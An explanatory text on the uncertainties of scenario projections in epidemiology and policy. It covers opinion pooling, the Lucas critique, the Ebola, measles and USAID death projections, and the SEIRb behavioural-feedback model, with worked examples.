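Each team sends the hub a probability distribution for each scenario, and the hub combines them into one ensemble per scenario. The two common ways of combining them can give very different results. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with two models that give bell curves for the number of new cases. Model A has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and model B has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5.

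The linear opinion pool averages probabilities. For any number of cases *x*, it takes the probability that each model gives to *x* or fewer and averages them:

$$F_{\text{pool}}(x) = \tfrac12 F_A(x) + \tfrac12 F_B(x).$$

Quantile averaging works the other way round. For any probability *p*, it takes the number of cases that each model puts at that quantile and averages those:

$$Q_{\text{avg}}(p) = \tfrac12 Q_A(p) + \tfrac12 Q_B(p).$$

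For example, the 97.5% quantile is 119.6 in model A and 129.8 in model B, so the average is 124.7. With bell curves, the result is another bell curve, here with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 7.5. The linear pool has the same mean but two humps, one near each model's own. Its variance is the average of the two variances plus the variance of the two means:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{pool}} = \frac{100 + 25}{2} + \frac{(100-110)^2 + (120-110)^2}{2} = 62.5 + 100 = 162.5.$$

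The linear pool has a standard deviation of 12.7 and a 95% interval of about 84 to 128, compared with 95 to 125 for quantile averaging. If hospitals can cope with 125 cases, the chance of exceeding their capacity is 8% under the linear pool and 2% under quantile averaging. Quantile averaging also gives a 50% probability to the range from 105 to 115, although model A gives it only 24% and model B 16%.

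Which method is right depends on why the models disagree. If A and B represent rival views of how the disease works, only one of which can be true, their disagreement is real uncertainty, and a linear pool keeps it. If they are noisy estimates of the same distribution, averaging the quantiles cancels some of the noise. The hub's organisers took the first view and, from the fourth round on, used a linear pool that drops the highest and lowest values. A linear pool of differing models is too wide when each model has the right amount of uncertainty on its own, but the extra width helps when the models are overconfident, as the hub's were.

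Both methods can lose information if each team reports only quantiles for each week. If half the runs have a wave in November and half have one in January, the weekly quantiles show a long, low plateau that appears in none of the runs. Sherratt and colleagues collected up to 100 complete simulated epidemics from each team in the European counterpart of the hub. From these they could calculate the timing of peaks and the total for the year, which they could not have calculated from weekly quantiles. When they averaged quantiles across models, the ensemble's intervals lost the high winter wave that some models projected for Spain and the repeated peaks for Belgium, but linear pooling kept them.

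### Exploratory modelling

A few scenarios can miss an important combination of policies and assumptions. In exploratory modelling, which Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation named in 1993, analysts run the model for thousands of these combinations without having to say how probable each one is. They look for a policy that does tolerably well under most sets of assumptions, and then for what the failures have in common.

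In the running example, suppose the hospitals can cope as long as no more than 15% of the city is infected at once. If R0 is 2.5, a lasting cut of 22% from day 14 is enough. But the early data fit any R0 from 2 to 4, and an R0 of 4 requires a 51% cut. An analyst who trusts the best fit would recommend 22%, while one who wants a policy that works in all four parameter sets would recommend 51% and accept that it may be far stricter than necessary.

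Ferguson and colleagues did something similar for Britain, with three packages of measures, four values of R0 and five triggers for switching distancing on. Distancing began when weekly intensive care cases passed the trigger and stopped when they fell to a quarter of it. With all four suppression measures and the lowest trigger, 60 cases a week, raising R0 from 2 to 2.6 increased projected deaths over two years from 5,600 to 12,000 and the share of time with distancing in force from 58% to 85%. A rule like this protects against a wrong estimate of R0 because a faster epidemic brings the restrictions back sooner, so underestimating R0 leads mostly to more months of distancing.

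The weakness of the approach is that the results depend on which combinations the analyst includes. A policy that works in 90% of the runs does not necessarily have a 90% chance of working, because the runs are not weighted by probability.

### Projections whose condition never comes true

The most quoted numbers from Report 9 are 510,000 deaths in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Both are projections for an epidemic with no control measures and no spontaneous change in behaviour, a scenario that Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely in the same sentence. Britain went into lockdown a week after the report, so comparing its actual death toll with 510,000 does little to show whether the projection was right.

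Nobody ever saw the epidemic that Ferguson and colleagues projected, but researchers can still check the projection in parts. With an R0 of 2.4, the model had 81% of the population infected. The SIR equations give 88%, and a model with households and uneven contacts should give a somewhat lower figure. The projected 510,000 deaths otherwise depend mostly on the fatality rate, which Ferguson and colleagues put at 0.9% of infected people, with a range from 0.4% to 1.4%. Deaths rise in proportion to this rate, so that range alone would put the projection anywhere from about 230,000 to 790,000. Changing R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 raises it only from 410,000 to 550,000. Later antibody surveys and death records could therefore have shown the projection to be badly off.

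A harder problem arises when an epidemic in which nobody is cautious is used as the baseline for judging a policy. If people would have been cautious anyway, the comparison credits the policy with preventing infections that people would have avoided by themselves. In the running example, a lasting 60% cut in contacts lowers the share ever infected from 89% to 11%, or by 78 percentage points. If people would have cut their contacts by 30% without being told to, the right baseline is 71% and the policy lowers the share by 60 points.

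In a well-known projection of the 2014 Ebola epidemic, Meltzer and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases, if there were no additional interventions and communities did not change their behavior. According to CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015), the original model projected about 226,000 cases in Liberia by 27 December 2014, before that correction, while the country had reported 8,012 by then.

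CDC explained in its *Questions and Answers* (2015) that the condition had not held, because of new treatment units, home care kits, community education and large changes in behaviour. That is a fair defence, and the original report had said that the higher projections would become very unlikely once the response was under way. The model had also passed a short-term test. Fitted to data up to late August, it gave 2,618 cases in Liberia for 9 September, compared with the 2,407 reported.

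But a two-week test provides little evidence about the accuracy of a run of almost five months. Meltzer and colleagues estimated that cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days. Over the 109 days from 9 September to 27 December, doubling every 15 days multiplies cases by about 150, and doubling every 20 days by about 44. The published range of 550,000 to 1.4 million reflected only uncertainty about unreported cases, not about the growth rate. Meltzer and colleagues did warn that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months. Liberia's weekly cases had peaked in mid-September, before the report came out, so the growth assumed in the projection was already ending.

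Sierra Leone is a better test. The same no-response projection gave about 7,600 cases by 27 December, and the country reported 9,409. The response cannot explain this gap, because it should have pushed cases below the projection. Better reporting could explain some of it. To account for missed cases, CDC multiplied reported cases by 2.5 in September and by 2.0 in the update, which gives about 19,000 projected and 18,800 actual cases. Even then, the epidemic with a response was as large as the model had projected without one, so the model probably underestimated how fast Ebola was spreading there. When a country does more than a scenario assumes and the outcome is still as bad or worse, that is evidence against the model.

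### Measles under falling vaccination

*Modeling Reemergence of Vaccine-Eliminated Infectious Diseases Under Declining Vaccination in the US* (Kiang, Bubar and colleagues, 2025) projects 25 years of measles, rubella, polio and diphtheria at different levels of childhood vaccination. The model simulates how infections arrive from abroad and spread, using vaccination rates from 2004 to 2023 (CIDRAP, *'On the precipice of disaster'*). Over the 25 years, the United States would have more than 850,000 measles cases at current vaccination rates, but fewer than 6,000 if vaccination rose by 5% (Scimex, *Low vaccination rates could help eliminated diseases return*). If vaccination fell by half, measles would become endemic again (permanently circulating) in 99.8% of simulations, after 4.9 years on average (Drug Topics, *Declining Childhood Vaccinations Could Increase Frequency of Infectious Disease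 Previously Eliminated*).

A 5% change can make such a difference because the country is close to a threshold. Measles has an R0 of about 15, so in the simplest model an outbreak dies out only if more than 93% of people are immune. *The 2025 United States Measles Crisis* puts coverage among kindergarten children at 92.7% in the 2023–24 school year. Two doses are about 96% effective, so 89% of those children are protected. Raising coverage by 5% would bring that to just over 93%. Older age groups have different levels of immunity, so this is only a rough guide to the full model.

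The main scenario assumes that vaccination stays at its current level for 25 years. Coverage had fallen from 95.2% in 2019–20, and if it keeps falling, the "current rates" projection will be too optimistic. AJMC (2025) lists three other things the model leaves out. Two of them, emergency vaccination during outbreaks and people changing their behaviour when measles is spreading, would reduce cases. The third is that unvaccinated people tend to mix with one another, which lets outbreaks take hold in places where the average coverage looks safe. This omission may matter a good deal, because nearly all cases in the 2025 outbreak had links to undervaccinated communities in Texas, New Mexico and Oklahoma.

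The case counts so far do not test the projection. The projected 850,000 cases over 25 years average 34,000 a year, and the United States had reported only 1,439 by early September 2025, but most of the projected cases would come after measles had become endemic. The loss of elimination status in other countries is more relevant evidence. Canada lost its status in 2025, and *Mobility between communities can reduce the impact of measles intervention* (2026) describes the United States as at risk of losing its own in 2026. Kumar and Lo (2026), in *Re-emergence of vaccine-preventable diseases in the post-elimination era*, count seven countries on three continents that lost the status in 2025 and 2026. Lo was also the senior author of the projection. These losses make the return of endemic measles in the United States more plausible, and perhaps sooner than the two decades that Stanford Medicine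 (2025) gave for current vaccination rates, but they do not show how many cases would follow.

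## Whether fitted parameters hold under a new policy

The measles projection assumes that people keep meeting one another as before, even in the runs where vaccination has halved and measles is widespread. Every scenario projection makes a similar assumption, because most of its parameters stay at the values that fitted the old data. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that this assumption fails whenever those parameters describe people's decisions.

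### The Lucas critique

Lucas was writing about the large statistical models that governments used to choose tax and monetary policy. Applied to any simulation, his argument goes like this:

1. A policy run changes some parameters and holds the others at their fitted values.
2. Some of the fixed ones summarise decisions, such as how many people someone meets or how much of a pay rise she spends.
3. People made those decisions with the old policy in mind, and they revise them when the policy changes.
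4. So the fixed parameters move too, and the run describes a population that never noticed the new policy.

The models he criticised calculate the next state of the economy as

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t),$$

where *y* is the state, *x* the policy, θ the fitted parameters and ε chance. The analyst changes *x* and leaves θ alone. Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the rule by which the government sets its policy.

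Lucas's best-known example concerns inflation. Output had tended to be high in years of high inflation, and the models of the time implied that a government could lower unemployment by keeping inflation permanently higher. In Lucas's account, sellers see the price of their own product at once but the general price level only later. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each seller mistakes part of the rise for stronger demand for her own goods and produces more. Suppose inflation has averaged 2%, and each point above this has raised output by 0.5%. A model fitted to those years projects that permanent inflation of 5% would raise output by 1.5%. But sellers would come to expect 5%, and output would return to its original level, because the fitted relationship held only for unexpected inflation.

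Lucas estimated the size of the error for an investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new machinery. The standard method treated every credit as permanent, although a government fighting a recession wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they buy now. With a cost of capital of 14% and machines that wear out at 15% a year, a credit that is usually absent for five years and then available for one raises the stock of machinery that firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method projects. In the extreme case, where the credit comes and goes every year, the factor is about seven. Lucas thought that more realistic delays would shrink these ratios, but that the effect might still be several times the standard estimate.

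To get those numbers, Lucas first had to model what firms expect. The critique alone doesn't determine the size of the error, which might be a factor of seven or too small to notice. It also doesn't apply to some parameters. For example, the time between catching measles and becoming infectious is the same under any vaccination policy. The transmission rate β depends partly on behaviour, because it is the chance of infection per contact, which is largely biological, multiplied by the number of contacts, which people choose. Even the recovery rate γ can partly reflect behaviour in a fitted model, because people who stay at home when they fall ill stop infecting others sooner.

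Lucas thought the problem only occasionally affects short-term forecasts. But he concluded that a model with an excellent forecasting record can still be useless for comparing policies, because the record comes from a period when the rules did not change. Keynesian economists tested for shifts in behaviour after policy changes, and disputed that his critique explained why unemployment and inflation both rose in the 1970s.

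### Modelling the choices themselves

Lucas's own remedy was to model people's decisions instead of the results. If their preferences stay the same under a new policy, a modeller can estimate those preferences and work out what people would choose. *The Downward Spiral* (Greenwood, Guner and Kopecky, 2025) does this for the US opioid epidemic. The people in its model decide whether to use opioids recreationally, how much to take and whether to work. They weigh the price, their income, their pain and the odds of addiction and death, which rise with the amount they use. Greenwood and colleagues fitted the model to 2019 data on how often people move between non-use, misuse, addiction and death, separately for people with and without a college degree.

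A model with fixed transition rates treats the same movements as constants. Suppose that 1,000 people start misusing opioids each year, 20% of them become addicted and 10% of those die, which makes 20 deaths. If a new treatment halves the risk of addiction, the fixed-rate model projects 10 deaths. In a choice model, safer opioids attract more users. Deaths end up above 20 if more than 2,000 people start, or if users take so much more that the odds climb back. Greenwood and colleagues found that lowering the odds of addiction can indeed increase deaths. (SOURCE, a system dynamics model of the same epidemic, lies somewhere in between, with rates that respond to the state of the epidemic but no explicit choices.)

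Whether that result holds for real people depends on how strongly they respond to risk, and the response in the model depends on assumptions about preferences that nobody can observe. The simulated people are mostly fully rational and know the odds. To match the early years of the epidemic, Greenwood and colleagues had to let them underestimate the risk of addiction, which drug companies had played down. They also adjusted how deadly opioids were in 2010 to match that year's death rate among addicts. These adjustments are reasonable, but because of them, the model's fit to past data only partly tests how well it represents people's choices.

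An easier version of the remedy keeps an existing model and replaces only its treatment of expectations. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* did this with two models of the US economy to simulate different rates of money growth. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon with showing that even the full remedy, the strategy of Lucas and his fellow economist Thomas Sargent, is open to the same critique. If people know that governments sometimes change their rules, they will have allowed for this, and the old data will already reflect their guesses about the new rule.

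System dynamics and agent-based modellers instead simulate the rules people actually follow. Forrester took General Electric's hiring rules from the company, where nobody was solving an optimisation problem. If managers hire by looking at orders and inventories, a policy that changes orders will also change hiring in the model, without any change in parameters. This works well for habits and procedures that outlast a policy, and it doesn't require anyone to be rational. But people can drop a rule of thumb when it stops working. In the Austrian agent-based model, firms extrapolate from recent inflation, which makes sense until a central bank convinces them that inflation is about to fall. Modellers can let agents switch between rules, but then they have to assume that the way agents switch stays the same.

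### Observed ranges and natural experiments

Another option is to project only policies that resemble past ones. If a city has closed its schools three times, the fitted effect of a closure already includes whatever parents did in response, so the modeller doesn't need to know why they did it. Deciding which policies are similar is difficult, because two tax credits of the same size have different effects if firms expect one to last and the other to end. This approach is also of limited use because governments most want projections for policies that nobody has tried. Lucas also rejected the hope that behaviour changes slowly enough for the old parameters to stay accurate for a few quarters, since people can respond immediately to a tax surcharge that is openly temporary.

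Natural experiments measure the response to a policy directly, by comparing places the policy reached with similar places it did not. When the painkiller OxyContin arrived, some American states regulated opioid prescriptions more strictly than others and allowed less advertising. Greenwood and colleagues used the difference in death rates between the stricter states and the rest to estimate how far misinformation had distorted people's beliefs. Evidence like this doesn't depend on a theory of how people make choices, but the result applies to those states in those years. A projection for another country, or for a much larger change, has to assume that the estimate still holds.

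### Parameters from another population

Carrying numbers across can cause errors even if nobody changes their behaviour. Murray and colleagues (2017) showed this in *A Comparison of Agent-Based Models and the Parametric G-Formula for Causal Inference*. The g-formula is a statistical method for estimating what would happen if everybody received a given treatment. In a simple case, where chance decides who gets the treatment *a*, it is

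$$P(\text{death under } a) = \sum_{l} P(\text{death} \mid a, l)\, P(l \mid a),$$

where *l* is something that happens along the way, such as a fever. In longer problems a computer simulates patients step by step, much as an agent-based model does. The difference lies in the source of the numbers. Researchers have used the g-formula with data from a single population, whereas agent-based models usually combine parameters from many studies.

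Suppose a drug halves the chance of fever but has no effect on deaths. Some patients have a hidden disease that kills 40% of them. Without the drug, the disease also raises the chance of fever from 40% to 80%. Half the patients in hospital A have the disease, compared with 10% in hospital B. A modeller projecting the drug's effect in B has B's fever rates but takes the death rates from a trial in A.

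| | Patients with fever | Deaths among those with fever | Deaths among those without | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, no drug | 60% | 26.7% | 10.0% | 20% |
| Hospital A, drug | 30% | 26.7% | 17.1% | 20% |
| Model of B, no drug | 44% | 26.7% | 10.0% | 17.3% |
| Model of B, drug | 22% | 26.7% | 17.1% | 19.2% |

In hospital A the numbers are consistent with each other, and the drug correctly appears to have no effect. Deaths among treated patients without fever are higher because the drug has removed the fever from some people who have the hidden disease. In the model of hospital B the numbers are no longer consistent. The true death rate there is 4% with or without the drug, but the model gives more than four times that and makes the drug appear to raise deaths. If the modeller fits the model to B's actual deaths by scaling all the death rates down until untreated deaths come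 to 4%, the drug still appears to raise deaths by 11%.

Murray and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated populations that differed in how common an unknown cause of death was. The agent-based model gave correct results when every input came from the target population. When any input came from another population, its mortality estimates were biased, and often its estimates of the treatment's effect were too, even where the true effect was zero. This bias could affect models like Covasim, whose dozens of default parameters come from published studies. In practice, the size of the bias depends on how much the populations differ in unmeasured ways.

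### Stand-ins that fail under a policy

The same problem can affect a fast approximation, such as an emulator, that is fitted to a slow simulator instead of to real data. Suppose an agent-based model has an R of 2.5 and a third of its infections happen at home. An approximation with a single transmission rate can closely reproduce the simulated epidemic as long as nothing changes. If an analyst then represents a 60% cut in contacts outside the home by lowering that rate by 60%, the approximation's R drops to 1.0 and infections stop growing. In the full model, by simple proportion, R drops only to 2.5 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4) = 1.5, because infections at home continue.

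Dyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models*, call a stand-in interventionally consistent if it agrees with the simulator under the policies of interest as well as at baseline. They train the stand-in on simulator runs that include those policies, and also fit a mapping from each policy to a change in the stand-in's parameters, which in this example would be a cut of 40% instead of 60%. In their tests, stand-ins trained only on baseline runs could lead a decision maker to choose worse policies, while those trained with the new method stayed close to the simulator. The method guarantees only agreement with the simulator, so if the policy would change parameters that the simulator holds fixed, the stand-in reproduces the error.

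### The projection of deaths from the end of USAID

A projection about the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid, has all of these problems. The Trump administration suspended most aid programmes in January 2025 and announced in March that it would cancel 83% of USAID's. *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues, 2025) projected more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five.

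A study of USAID funding used data on 133 countries from 2001 to 2021 and sorted each country's funding in each year into four bands, from under $2 to over $7 per person. A regression compared death rates across the bands, controlling for fixed differences between countries and for income, sanitation, doctors and similar factors. Mortality was 15% lower in the top band than in the bottom one, and deaths from HIV/AIDS were 65% lower. By this estimate, USAID prevented 91.8 million deaths in 21 years.

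Cavalcanti and colleagues extended every variable to 2030 and entered the results into the same regression. One scenario kept funding at its 2023 level, and the other cut it by 83% in 2025 and to zero from 2026. The model is a microsimulation whose units are countries, not people. When a country falls from the top funding band to the bottom, the model immediately divides its death rate by 0.85, an 18% rise. Projected deaths therefore jump to 2.5 million in 2026 and then decline slightly each year. The interval around the 14 million, from 8.5 to 19.7 million, comes from 1,000 runs with different parameter values, so it doesn't include uncertainty about whether the old relationship applies to a sudden withdrawal of funding.

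Projections of deaths after an aid cut could be too high or too low. Average funding per person roughly doubled over the two decades, so the data contain little evidence about abrupt endings. Trained nurses and wells outlast the money that paid for them, which would delay deaths, but a clinic that closes overnight may leave its patients worse off than if they had always gone elsewhere. Governments also respond to cuts. Zambia lost $340 million in American support, and according to Health Policy Watch's *Adjusting to a Post-PEPFAR World*, it cut male circumcision and community testing to protect the drug supply of 1.3 million people with HIV. That saves lives now but leads to more infections later, and parameters fitted to years of rising aid would not capture this effect.

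Cavalcanti and colleagues argue that outside events such as wars or recessions may change future mortality, but that the difference between the two scenarios should remain valid. That argument holds for events that would happen in both scenarios, but Zambia's decision happens only in the scenario with the cuts, so it changes the difference.

The scenario's assumption of an 83% funding cut has not held either. Cavalcanti and colleagues took that figure from the share of programmes cancelled and applied it to the money. In 2026 the same research group put the loss of USAID funding at nearly 40%, as quoted in CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*. The original paper describes its projection as a worst case, although a UCLA press release called it the most probable scenario.

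Critics have mostly attacked the estimate of lives USAID has already saved, on which the projection depends. In Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026), Aaron Brown calculates that if the world's death rate had stayed at its 2001 level, about 79 million more people would have died by 2021, fewer than USAID supposedly saved. Allowing for an ageing population raises that to 160 million, and USAID would still account for more than half. The comparison is not decisive, because aid can also prevent deaths from rising. Without treatment, HIV deaths might have risen sharply. Still, more than half is a large share for an agency that spent less than $3 per person a year in the average country.

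Brown's better argument compares the paper with the group's own follow-up. *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding* reports that high levels of aid from all donors together went with 23% lower mortality, and projects that cutting that aid by 11% a year would cause 9.4 million deaths by 2030. Such a cut removes 44% of global aid within five years, whereas USAID handled about a sixth of it, yet the follow-up projects fewer deaths than the paper does for the loss of USAID. A likely explanation is that countries with a lot of USAID money also get a lot from other donors, and the paper's main regression does not control for that other aid. The paper's 15% reduction in mortality would then partly reflect other donors' aid, and applying it to the loss of USAID alone would overstate the deaths.

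*I Tried Reproducing That Lancet Study About USAID Cuts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran a simplified regression without the control variables. Sorting countries into bands across the whole period gave 14% lower mortality in the top band, close to the published figure. Sorting them separately within each year gave 6%, and a negative binomial model gave 5%, neither statistically significant. A commenter objected that mixed results should be expected because dropping the controls weakens the test. That is a fair reply to the post's charge that the researchers had picked favourable specifications, but the estimated effect still varies more than twofold with modelling choices that are hard to settle. The original regression found no significant link between USAID funding and deaths from injuries, which aid should hardly affect, and this counts against the idea that it only picked up a general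 trend.

Other estimates multiply the money lost by the number of lives each programme saves per dollar. *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts* (Kenny and Sandefur, 2025) estimates 500,000 to 1 million lives lost from the fall in actual spending, compared with Cavalcanti and colleagues' 1.8 million for 2025. These figures follow the real cuts more closely, but they also assume that the last dollar spent saved as many lives as the average dollar.

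There is still little observed data. *How U.S. HIV Funding Cuts Quickly Affected Care in East Africa* (Colliver, 2026) reports that new enrolment in HIV care fell by 59% in the first five weeks at clinics in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania, while the programmes kept treating existing patients. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, found that the number of people on treatment supported by PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, fell by 3.7 million across 31 countries. About 2.9 million of them were in South Africa, which already paid for its own HIV drugs, so many probably stayed on treatment. Some of the fall may also be due to missing reports.

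Zambian figures presented at the AIDS 2026 conference show how hard deaths are to count. Clinics lost contact with about 120,000 patients in 2025, 15% more than the year before, with losses peaking in March. Yet recorded deaths among people on treatment seemed to be falling. The presenters did not take this as good news, because 45% of deaths in Zambia happen outside health facilities and the records leave out patients whom nobody can trace. Brown points to Egypt, where fewer people died in May 2025 than in May 2024, but grants that one month in a country that is not among the poorest proves little.

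The first study to gather actual numbers on HIV deaths after the cuts came out only in December 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *It's the first study to gauge what actually happened with HIV deaths*). Such a count can check one part of the projection, but the projected 14 million deaths cover all causes in 133 countries, many of which do not register most deaths.

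## People who respond to the epidemic

When American aid fell, Zambia's government moved money to protect HIV treatment, a decision the projection of deaths could not include. Almost everyone also changes their behaviour in response to an epidemic. As deaths rise, people stay at home and governments close schools, which slows the spread of the disease. As deaths fall, both relax these precautions. This loop between the epidemic and people's behaviour is called behavioural feedback.

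### Behaviour from outside the model or inside it

Most epidemic models treat behaviour as exogenous, meaning that it is set outside the model. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that 70% of people with symptoms would isolate, however many people died in the simulation. Intensive care admissions could trigger distancing policies in their model, but compliance did not respond to the epidemic. Other modellers feed in a data series, such as phone records of how much people travel. That works for reconstructing the past, because the series already reflects whatever made people change their habits. For a projection, the modeller has to assume how the series continues.

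The alternative is to make behaviour endogenous by calculating it inside the model from the model's current state. If a policy reduces deaths, the run then includes people's reaction to the lower number. Rahmandad and Sterman did this when they let contacts fall as cases rose. Few models that forecast COVID-19 deaths in the United States did anything similar. In *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19*, Jadbabaie, Sarker and Shah (2023) found only one that explicitly assumed policy would change as the pandemic got worse.

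### The SEIRb model

Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, added a single feedback loop to the SEIR model and called the result SEIRb, with a *b* for behaviour. The transmission rate is no longer a constant:

$$\beta = \frac{\beta_0\, w}{(1 + \alpha f')^{c}}$$

Here β₀ is the transmission rate when nobody is worried, *w* is the effect of the weather, and *f′* is the perceived risk of death. The parameters α and *c* (γ in the original paper) set how strongly people react to that risk. Perceived risk lags the actual death rate. The lag can be shorter when deaths are rising than when they are falling, since people may take up precautions faster than they drop them.

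Suppose that in the city of one million, with an R0 of 2.5, each perceived death per day adds 0.5 to the bracket, *c* is 1 and the weather has no effect. While nearly everyone is susceptible, R = 2.5/(1 + 0.5 × deaths per day), which equals 1 at three deaths a day. Infections grow when there are fewer deaths than that and shrink when there are more, so the loop pulls R towards 1. If 1% of infected people die, three deaths a day means 300 infections a day, or about 11% of the city in a year at that rate. Daily infections fall slowly as fewer people remain susceptible.

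This response can limit what a policy achieves. Suppose a city has three deaths a day with R at 1, and a mask rule cuts transmission by 20%. With fixed behaviour, R drops to 0.8 and stays there, and the epidemic fades. In SEIRb, people relax as deaths fall, and R returns to 1 at two deaths a day. The rule cuts daily deaths by a third but does not end the epidemic.

The delays produce waves. In the SEIR version of the example, infections grow at a rate of 0.13 a day. If deaths follow infections by three weeks and few people have reacted yet, then by the time the city reaches three deaths a day, daily infections have grown about fifteenfold in three weeks, from 300 to about 4,500. Three weeks later 45 people are dying each day, and once people fully perceive this, R drops to about 0.1. Infections collapse, deaths then fall, people become less cautious, and a new wave begins. With short delays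 the swings are smaller, and the city settles near the level at which R is 1.

Jadbabaie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different equation, in which people adjust how quickly they add or drop contacts. Its three parameters describe a constant tendency, the reaction to the number of cases and the reaction to their growth. The equation's forecasts of state-level cases one, three and four weeks ahead were about as good as those of CDC's ensemble, which combined at least 30 models. The fitted parameters did not lead to zero cases in any state, because the reaction weakens as cases decline. The researchers suggest reacting to the total number of cases since the start of the epidemic, which never falls.

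The Lucas critique applies to a feedback loop too, since α and *c* also describe people's choices and may change when people grow tired of restrictions or get a vaccine. The loop also lumps all precautions together. *Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility* (2026), which uses a similar term, notes that it cannot separate the effects of masks, ventilation and distancing, so a government would need other data to estimate the effect of masks alone.

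### 490,210 forecasts of COVID-19 deaths

Before building SEIRb, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan looked at which kinds of model had forecast well. The CDC had been collecting forecasts from research teams since April 2020. The three researchers took 490,210 of these forecasts, made with 61 models over almost a year. The forecasts covered weekly deaths in the states, the territories and the whole country, from one to 20 weeks ahead. The researchers sorted the models by type and compared their errors, relative to population, on forecasts for the same place, date and horizon.

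On average, the error grew by about 8% for each extra week. If that compounds, a 20-week forecast is off by about four times as much as a one-week forecast. The best type of model depended on the horizon:

- In the first few weeks, curve-fitting and machine-learning models, and ensembles, beat compartmental models that ran freely from their initial conditions.
- Beyond four or five weeks, the compartmental models did better. The equations for infection and recovery limit which futures are possible, while a flexible curve can fit the past very well and then go almost anywhere.
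- Compartmental models that reset their state to match recent data before projecting, as a filter does, were the best on average at both short and long range. Only 9% of the models did this.

These are associations, and Rahmandad and colleagues point out that teams that reset the state may also have been more sophisticated in other ways. Models of the same type also differed a great deal. The comparison provides very little evidence about agent-based models, because forecasts of deaths were submitted from only one of the models that simulated individuals.

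SEIRb was a test of these ideas. It had only the four SEIR stocks for each state, with no age groups, vaccines or variants. For each of 46 weekly dates from May 2020 to March 2021, they fitted it to the deaths and cases up to that date, reset the exposed and infected stocks once, and projected 20 weeks ahead. Then they repeated the exercise with one feature removed at a time:

| Version | Effect on the forecasts |
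|---|---|
| Full SEIRb | Better than the median of all the models |
| Without behavioural feedback | Clearly worse than the median, and worse than most individual models |
| Without state resetting | Worse in the short run, but not beyond eight weeks |
| Without weather | Worse, especially at longer horizons |

Against the individual models in CDC's collection, the full version was among the top ten at short range and second best beyond five weeks.

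Rahmandad and colleagues built SEIRb after the events, so it probably benefited from hindsight, while the other teams had forecast in real time. This weakens the ranking of SEIRb against their models more than the comparison between versions of SEIRb, which all had the same hindsight. But that comparison is between feedback and a transmission rate that changes only with the weather, and many forecasting teams had let transmission vary over time. It therefore shows that models need to allow for changing behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that they need a feedback loop to do so.

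The data also stop before the Delta variant and before vaccination had much effect on deaths. Epidemics in different states rose and fell together, so a model that happened to get the autumn 2020 wave right is scored as accurate dozens of times. The comparison covers only point estimates of deaths, not cases or the width of the intervals.

A constant forecast, which assumes that deaths will stay at their latest level, beat many of the models at various horizons. The feedback loop explains this, because if R tends to return to 1, infections stay roughly level, and so do deaths a few weeks later. The best models beat the constant forecast at every horizon, but their advantage stopped growing after about 12 weeks.

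These results seem to conflict with the argument by Castro and colleagues that nobody can forecast the turning point of an epidemic because exponential growth magnifies small errors in R. When people respond to deaths, an R of 1.2 leads to more deaths, then to more caution, and the growth stops. This limits the error in forecasts of the number of deaths, although the timing of each peak remains hard to forecast.

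More recent work suggests that the benefit of modelling behaviour depends on the place. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) compares a seasonal SEIR model with one in which people also adjust their behaviour to the risk. In Texas, Arizona and California, the seasonal model projected a rapid decline and missed the resurgence. Adding this behavioural feedback reduced the median error in those states by 31% to 56% over 60 and 90 days. It helped little where the seasons already explained most of the change in transmission, and in one comparison the seasonal model was slightly more accurate at 90 days.

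### When the data reveal how people respond

A feedback loop helps only if modellers can estimate its strength. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan tested whether they can by using SEIRb to generate 100 artificial epidemics with the same parameters but different random disturbances to transmission. They then fitted the model, without the disturbances, to the daily deaths from the first 60, 120 or 365 days. They treated three parameters as unknown: the transmission rate β₀, people's sensitivity to deaths, and the time people take to perceive a change in risk.

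With 60 days of data, the estimates of β₀ were already accurate, but those of the two behavioural parameters were badly off and became reliable only once the data included a full wave. Before the first peak, people have hardly begun to react, so the death data contain almost no information about how strongly they will react. The result held for perception delays between 20 and 200 days, because a longer delay also makes the first wave longer. It also held when the model included seasonal effects, fading immunity and new variants, all of which can produce waves themselves.

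They also projected deaths for the following year, and repeated the exercise with a plain SEIR model and with SEIRb fitted to data on contacts as well as deaths. The table gives the change in projection error relative to SEIRb fitted to 60 days of deaths:

| Data up to | SEIRb, deaths only | SEIRb, deaths and contacts | SEIR without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 60 | 0 (reference) | −8% | −11% |
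| Day 120 | −36% | −79% | +93% |
| Day 365 | −82% | −82% | −36% |

Contact data help most at 120 days, when adding them to death data cuts the remaining error to about a third. After a year they add nothing, because the death data already show how people respond. Even a small sample of contacts from the first wave was useful, which is a reason to start contact surveys early.

The plain SEIR model has the smallest error of the three at day 60 because it has only one unknown parameter and the feedback loop it omits has had little effect by then. This could easily mislead a team into trusting the model, but by day 120 its error is three times that of SEIRb. With more data, its estimate of β₀ becomes more precise but moves further from the true value.

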